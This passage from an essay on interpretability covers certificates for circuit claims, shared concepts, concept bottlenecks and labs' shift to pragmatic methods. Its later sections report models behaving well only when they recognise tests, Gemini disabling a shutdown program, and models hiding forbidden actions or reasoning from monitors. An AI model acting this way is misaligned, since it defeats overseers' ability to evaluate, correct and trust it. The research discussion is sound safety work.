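Any test also covers only a sample of inputs, so a reading can pass by luck. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to rule this out. Suppose we list every mechanism for which a claim would be false and find the one that is hardest to tell apart from the network's real mechanism. The information distance, D*, is the average amount of evidence that one intervention gives against this nearest rival, if we choose our interventions as well as possible:

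D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of intervention, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its possible results. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from θ would count against θ′.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. This was the situation with the two parity networks whose outputs matched exactly at one delay, as long as we could observe only those outputs. If D* is positive, we can establish the claim, but any procedure that is sure to do so needs on average at least

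log(1/α)/D*

interventions. The logarithm is the natural one, and α is the highest probability we accept of asserting the claim when it is false. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3. If D* is 0.1, we need about 30 interventions, and if it is 0.001, about 3,000.

For a claim about a circuit, we can calculate D* directly. Suppose we claim that swapping the outputs of certain attention heads makes a model give the source's answer on more than 90% of prompts. The nearest rival is a mechanism with a success rate of exactly 90%. With α = 0.05, the minimum depends on the true rate:

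| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | about 1,260 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,230 |

A claim that holds by one percentage point takes about four times as much testing to establish as one that holds by two. A claim that is true by a very small margin can therefore be impractical to establish, even with full access to the network.

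Researchers usually test each set of heads on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set scores above the threshold. He and colleagues checked this practice on six GPT-2 models for which they had calculated the true success rates. They found that researchers using it would accept claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Such errors happen because a set that truly works on 89.5% of prompts will often work on 91 out of 100 by chance. These claims were chosen to be close to the threshold, so 38% is not the error rate for circuit claims in general. Across a wider range of false claims about Pythia models, researchers using 100 prompts would accept a false claim 12% of the time.

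As an alternative, He and colleagues propose a certificate, a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. Researchers update the accumulated evidence after each intervention and assert the claim only when it reaches 1/α, or 20 to 1 for α = 0.05. The error rate stays below α no matter how often they check the results. In 3,600 trials on the near-threshold claims about GPT-2, the certificate produced no false assertions.

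### What 220 certificates establish

He and colleagues tried certificates on seven chatbot-style models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, for which nobody knew the correct reading. The tasks were naming the person who receives something, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. In each case, a search proposed small sets of attention heads and a pilot study estimated how well they worked. Before the first live intervention, the researchers recorded each claim as "at most k heads are enough" and predicted how much testing it would need.

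They tested 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, and every certified set passed a further check on new prompts. The three uncertified claims could still be true. These counts exclude the search and the pilot, which took about 8 million interventions on stored activations, compared with 340,000 for the certificates.

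Establishing that no smaller set would do is much harder, because one has to rule out every smaller set. Checking all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and checking all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, He and colleagues certified the exact size of the smallest set.

They also certified claims about refusal. In five models, 120 to 200 live interventions were enough to establish that removing one direction from the activations stops refusals for more than 90% of harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 such requests, down from between 65% and 91%. An engineer could use this result without knowing what the direction represents. It might represent that a request is harmful or that the model is going to refuse, and the certificate does not establish which of these is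 correct.

A certificate protects against unlucky samples but not against a poorly chosen test. If a flexible map makes a random network pass every swap, the network would still be certified as passing, because its success rate really is high. He and colleagues note that their method also works for learned directions and sparse features.

The certified claims about heads are similarly narrow, covering which components carry a variable but leaving much of its meaning open. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". In the source sentence, only the giver changes, to Mary, so the answer is "John". If copying the outputs of three heads from the source makes the model answer "John", those heads carry enough information to determine the answer. That information might be the name "John" or the fact that the answer is the second person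 named, since either would produce the same result. Neither reading explains how earlier layers identified the giver.

Another swap could separate the two readings. We could copy the same heads' outputs into a run on "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a drink to". If the heads carry a name, the model should lean towards "John", which is not in the sentence. If they carry a position, it should answer "Paul".

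## Whether complete readability is a reasonable aim

Those attention heads may carry the name "John" or a position in the sentence, and we already have words for both possibilities. To understand a network completely, researchers would have to describe in human terms every internal state it uses and explain how those states combine to produce its outputs. They might fail because some of the network's concepts have no human counterpart, or because there are too many states to describe.

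### When two agents share a concept

People face a version of this problem whenever they talk. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) imagine Alice and Bob hearing in a story that a fox jumped. Each updates a private model of the world with different variables, so it isn't obvious what it means for Alice and Bob to understand the sentence in the same way. A researcher who wants to put a network's concepts into words has the same difficulty, with the network in Bob's place.

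Children often learn a word from a handful of examples. Suppose a word could stand for any yes-or-no rule about what a child sees. Two black-or-white pixels can form four pictures, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. To single one out, the child would need to hear the right answer for all four pictures. With ten pixels, the child would need 1,024 examples, and with a million, far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore be choosing from a much smaller set of possible meanings.

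Wentworth and Lorell start from the idea that simple words name clusters of similar things, which a child has already noticed before hearing the word. They argue that two agents' clusters will match if three conditions hold:

- Predictive agreement: both agents expect the same things of new cases.
- Mediation: once we know which cluster something belongs to, its features tell us nothing more about each other.
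- Redundancy: we can still identify the cluster with high confidence if we ignore any one feature.

Dogs roughly meet the last two conditions. Hearing an animal bark makes it more likely that the animal has a wet nose, but if we already know it is a dog, the bark adds almost nothing. We can also recognise a dog without seeing its tail.

Wentworth and Lorell tested the last two conditions on a standard dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements for each flower. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points, to stand in for Alice and Bob. Mediation held exactly, because the program assumes it. In Alice's run, the losses from leaving out each measurement in turn added up to 0.168 bits. Even with all four measurements, each run was slightly unsure which cluster a flower belonged to, by 0.099 bits on average. According to their theorem, someone who knew Bob's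 label for a flower should be unsure of Alice's by at most the sum of these numbers:

0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits

The true figure was 0.222 bits. The initial uncertainty about a label was about 1.57 bits, so knowing one run's label removed about 86% of the uncertainty about the other's.

This case was easy because both runs used the same four measurements. A person and a network may not start with the same features, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that one would first have to match those. They hope to base the matching ultimately on a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time. They also don't yet know how to allow for agents whose predictions differ slightly, and they admit that cluster labels cannot capture the meaning of most everyday words.

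The conditions still suggest where translation might fail. If a chess program predicts the winner much better than any person can, it does not have predictive agreement with us, so the theorem gives no assurance that its concepts match ours. But the conditions are sufficient for two agents to share a concept, not necessary, so a concept that fails one of them may still be intelligible. For example, some of the networks that He and colleagues studied keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This violates redundancy, because we can't tell which it is if we ignore a single digit, yet people understand "odd" and "even" well.

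### New words for a network's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo made in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program had recognised some general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand.

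Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. A good new word has to be general enough to use often, unlike a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, but specific enough to be informative, unlike "thing". New words can also guard against wishful labelling. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in unknown ways.

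They also added words to a language model's vocabulary, using examples of preferred responses to find vectors for the words without changing the model's weights. People could then use the words in ordinary prompts. Two words stood for human concepts, the length of a response and the variety among several responses, and both changed the model's responses as intended. Another stood for the model's own concept of a good response, so people could use it in a prompt and study what the model wrote.

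Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it. The word lets researchers refer to the concept while they investigate it. A network should not count as readable just because every state has a name, if half the names are new and nobody can explain them.

Hewitt and colleagues agree that combinations of existing words may be able to describe any concept, but say that the descriptions could be too long to use. Without the word "house", we would have to explain the idea every time, and we could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for new words. But if every concept has some description in ordinary language, however long, then the obstacle to complete readability is the amount of work rather than a limit on what people can think.

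Others expect the gap to close by itself as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that it will probably widen, because machines will increasingly do things that people cannot. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's response, and nobody knows how to reason about why. The second point is stronger, because a machine can be better than people without having different concepts. For example, a chess program could beat every human by counting the value of the pieces, as beginners do, and looking many more moves ahead.

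Chess has also provided the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Researchers had already found internal states in chess programs that tracked human ideas such as king safety. Hewitt and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2023) instead looked for concepts new to people in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title in classical, blitz or women's classical chess. Hewitt and colleagues report that the teaching succeeded, and conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable.

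The experiment tested only four people, all among the strongest chess players in the world. The researchers deliberately chose such players because a learner can only pick up ideas slightly beyond what they already know. They also selected concepts that seemed teachable, so the experiment does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. And a grandmaster who starts to choose AlphaZero's moves may have learned its concept or a different one that leads to the same moves. The experiment is good evidence that people can understand some concepts they did not already have, but much weaker evidence that they could learn all such concepts.

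### Networks that have to use human concepts

The opposite remedy is to build a network that must use our concepts. In a concept bottleneck, also called a semantic bottleneck, one part of the network turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen and labelled. The other part sees only these scores:

concept scores: c = g(x)

answer: y = f(c)

For example, a network that identifies birds might first have to score each photograph for "red wings" and "long beak". A person could then read the scores and correct any that were wrong.

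A concept bottleneck can reduce accuracy because its labels may leave out something the task needs. Suppose we have 100 photographs of birds that all have red wings and long beaks. Sixty show a species with yellow legs and 40 show a species with black legs. An unrestricted network could use the legs to classify every photograph correctly. A network restricted to wings and beaks can't do better than 60%, which it gets by always choosing the more common species. Adding a label for leg colour would remove the loss of accuracy. The loss therefore depends on how well people have chosen the concepts, and for many tasks nobody knows the full list.

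A network can also get around the restriction, because its concept scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no. Suppose a trained network scores "red wings" at 0.9 when the legs are yellow and 0.8 when they are black. Both scores mean "yes", so the label looks right for every photograph. But the second part of the network can identify the species with 100% accuracy by naming one when the score is above 0.85 and the other when it is below. This is leakage, in which a labelled unit carries information beyond what its label describes. Someone who read the scores would think that the network had told the species apart by their wings.

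Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, and the accuracy would fall back to 60%. The network could still leak information through wrong labels. If it scored "long beak" at 0 for every bird with black legs, it would again identify all 100 birds, but its beak score would be wrong for 40 of them. Training that penalises wrong labels makes this less likely.

Researchers can check for leakage by changing a concept's score. If they lower "red wings" from 0.9 to 0.8 and the predicted species changes, the prediction depends on more than whether the wings are red. A lower score might just reflect a blurred photograph, so they would also want to compare birds whose wings are equally clear. If the network is leaky, the score would still vary with leg colour among those birds.

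A bottleneck also leaves the layers before it uninterpreted. The score for "red wings" might depend on a tag in the corner of the photograph, as the answer "horse" once did. And if AlphaZero had been limited to concepts that chess players already had, grandmasters might have had nothing new to learn from it. A bottleneck suits tasks where experts know which properties matter and want the decision based on them, but it is less suitable for finding out what an unrestricted network has learned.

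### The hope of reading everything

The most ambitious aim is to read networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) explains that people would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. Ordinary tests can't support this claim because they measure average performance on a certain range of inputs, and the claim must also hold in the worst case, on inputs unlike any in the tests. A complete list of the model's features might help, because researchers could go through it and in some sense cover everything the model does.

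Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and says it has a significant chance of not working. One difficulty is that there are far more combinations of features than features, and a model might lie only when a particular combination occurs. Checking every feature would be enough only if researchers could work out what each one does more or less independently of the others.

The essay also defends starting with small parts instead of the questions people care about most, because it is easy to find misleading evidence for a plausible idea. For example, an image model may have features for dogs' snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and combine them into a dog's head in the next. A probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog head" direction, although the model has not yet combined the features. Olah compares a thorough understanding of small circuits to the foundations of mathematics.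 Mathematicians rarely work from the axioms, but they can go back to them to check a claim.

Olah hopes that features are organised in a way that makes their large number manageable. Some neurons in language models respond to a particular word in a particular language. If there were such features for 1,000 words in each of ten languages, a researcher could describe all 10,000 with one rule, a list of words and a list of languages. People can similarly understand a large database without reading every entry.

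If this fails, other AI systems might interpret the networks instead. Olah thinks there is a significant chance that this will be very important, but prefers an understanding that people can reach themselves, partly because we would have to trust the AI systems doing the checking. A network might also be "readable" only to another model, which could produce a correct account of it that no person could follow. That account might be useful, but it would not give researchers the understanding they had hoped for.

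In 2023, Olah saw two main obstacles, superposition and the size of the models. Cammarata now argues that the first was largely a mistake and that the outlook is much better than it had seemed. Even if that is right, size remains an obstacle, because hundreds of thousands of readable neurons may contribute to a single token. Timing also matters. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of the possibility of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. If such systems arrived in three years, achieving complete readability in 30 would be too late for that.

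### Two laboratories change direction

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. They now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and then a proxy task, a smaller task they can test on today's models. Success at the task should give them good reason to think they have made progress on the larger problem.

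Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour in the usual tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a direction for this awareness in the model's activations, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a complete account of the model to do this. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also contain concepts related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misconduct, but they doubt that this happened.

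Their experience with sparse autoencoders was another reason for the change. For much of 2024 they had worked on making these reconstruct activations more accurately, and had succeeded. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one in which autoencoder features were worse than an ordinary probe at detecting harmful prompts. They now suspect that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made good progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb.

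Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it does not involve looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

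Some critics reply that this way of choosing projects could rule out the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have begun if they had needed to show a benefit within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true, and disagree among themselves about how much open-ended research there should be. They think some researchers should pursue it, but expect that too many will because it is enjoyable. They do not claim that complete reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop attempting it.

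Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team previously aimed mainly to understand models fully by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still studies how models think and generalise.

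Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency. Until now, people have monitored models partly by reading their written reasoning, but this may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they need answers before a complete theory is available.

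According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. This fits earlier results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose descriptions of activations revealed when a model suspected it was being tested but often got specific details wrong.

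Neither announcement is strong evidence that complete readability is impossible. Both teams decided that they could do more good in the next few years with partial readings. If powerful AI were 50 years away, the same facts about networks might justify pursuing complete readability instead. But two of the best-equipped groups in the field, with full access to their own models, found complete readability very hard, which is some evidence that it may be out of reach.

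### Does judging by results bring back accuracy?

One critic of the new approach thinks it will lead researchers to neglect understanding. Interpretability research can succeed by teaching us something about a model or by improving a result we care about, such as how many lies we catch, and it can do one without the other. Methods that look inside a model usually take more work than methods that don't, so if researchers judge both by the result, they will often choose the simpler one. Over time, they will abandon work that taught them something but did not improve the result, and will stop asking separately whether they have understood the model.

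The critic gives natural language autoencoders as an example. Researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so the method does not explain the model's mechanism. The invented details in the descriptions might also make the method unsafe for monitoring. The criticism seems fair as a point about understanding, but too harsh on the method's practical value, since the descriptions helped researchers find the faulty training data that made Claude answer in Russian.

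Nanda and colleagues offer the good reply that a task can itself test understanding. For example, one research group can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another can try to identify it. Or a researcher can use a theory of how the model works to predict what an intervention will do, and then check. Swapping an internal state between two runs is such a task. A researcher who succeeds at it has learned more than how often the model is right.

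The new standard measures how well the researcher's method works, so strictly speaking it does not bring back behavioural accuracy. But a method, like a network, can get the right results on the wrong basis. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". If all the lies in the test contained such admissions, the detector would get a perfect score, but it would miss any model that lied without admitting it. The horse classifier failed in the same way when someone removed the tag.

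The edge detector's unused brightness unit, C, shows that the result of a readability test depends on the task we choose. If the task is to pick out bright pictures, we can get every answer right by reading C. But anyone who thinks the network uses brightness to find edges will wrongly predict what happens to the output when we change C. Both tasks can be scored clearly, but only the second tests a claim about how the network works.

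Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and check the result by asking it questions. If its accuracy falls, the method appears to have worked. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models treated this way and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have released a model that might still give the information to someone who found a way to extract it. Researchers could also score methods on whether anyone can recover the knowledge, but they are more likely to think of that test once they suspect the knowledge is still there.

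Judging by results can lead back to the old problem if the results are all of one kind, especially when a monitor does well on known cases and nobody investigates why.

Partial readings also cannot provide the guarantee that made complete readability attractive. Suppose a perfect monitor finds no lies in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations. We can then be 95% confident that the model lies in fewer than about 0.1% of conversations like these. This bound is useful, but a model that has a million conversations a day could still lie in almost 1,000 of them. The bound also does not apply to kinds of conversation missing from the sample, which Olah's "never" was supposed to cover.
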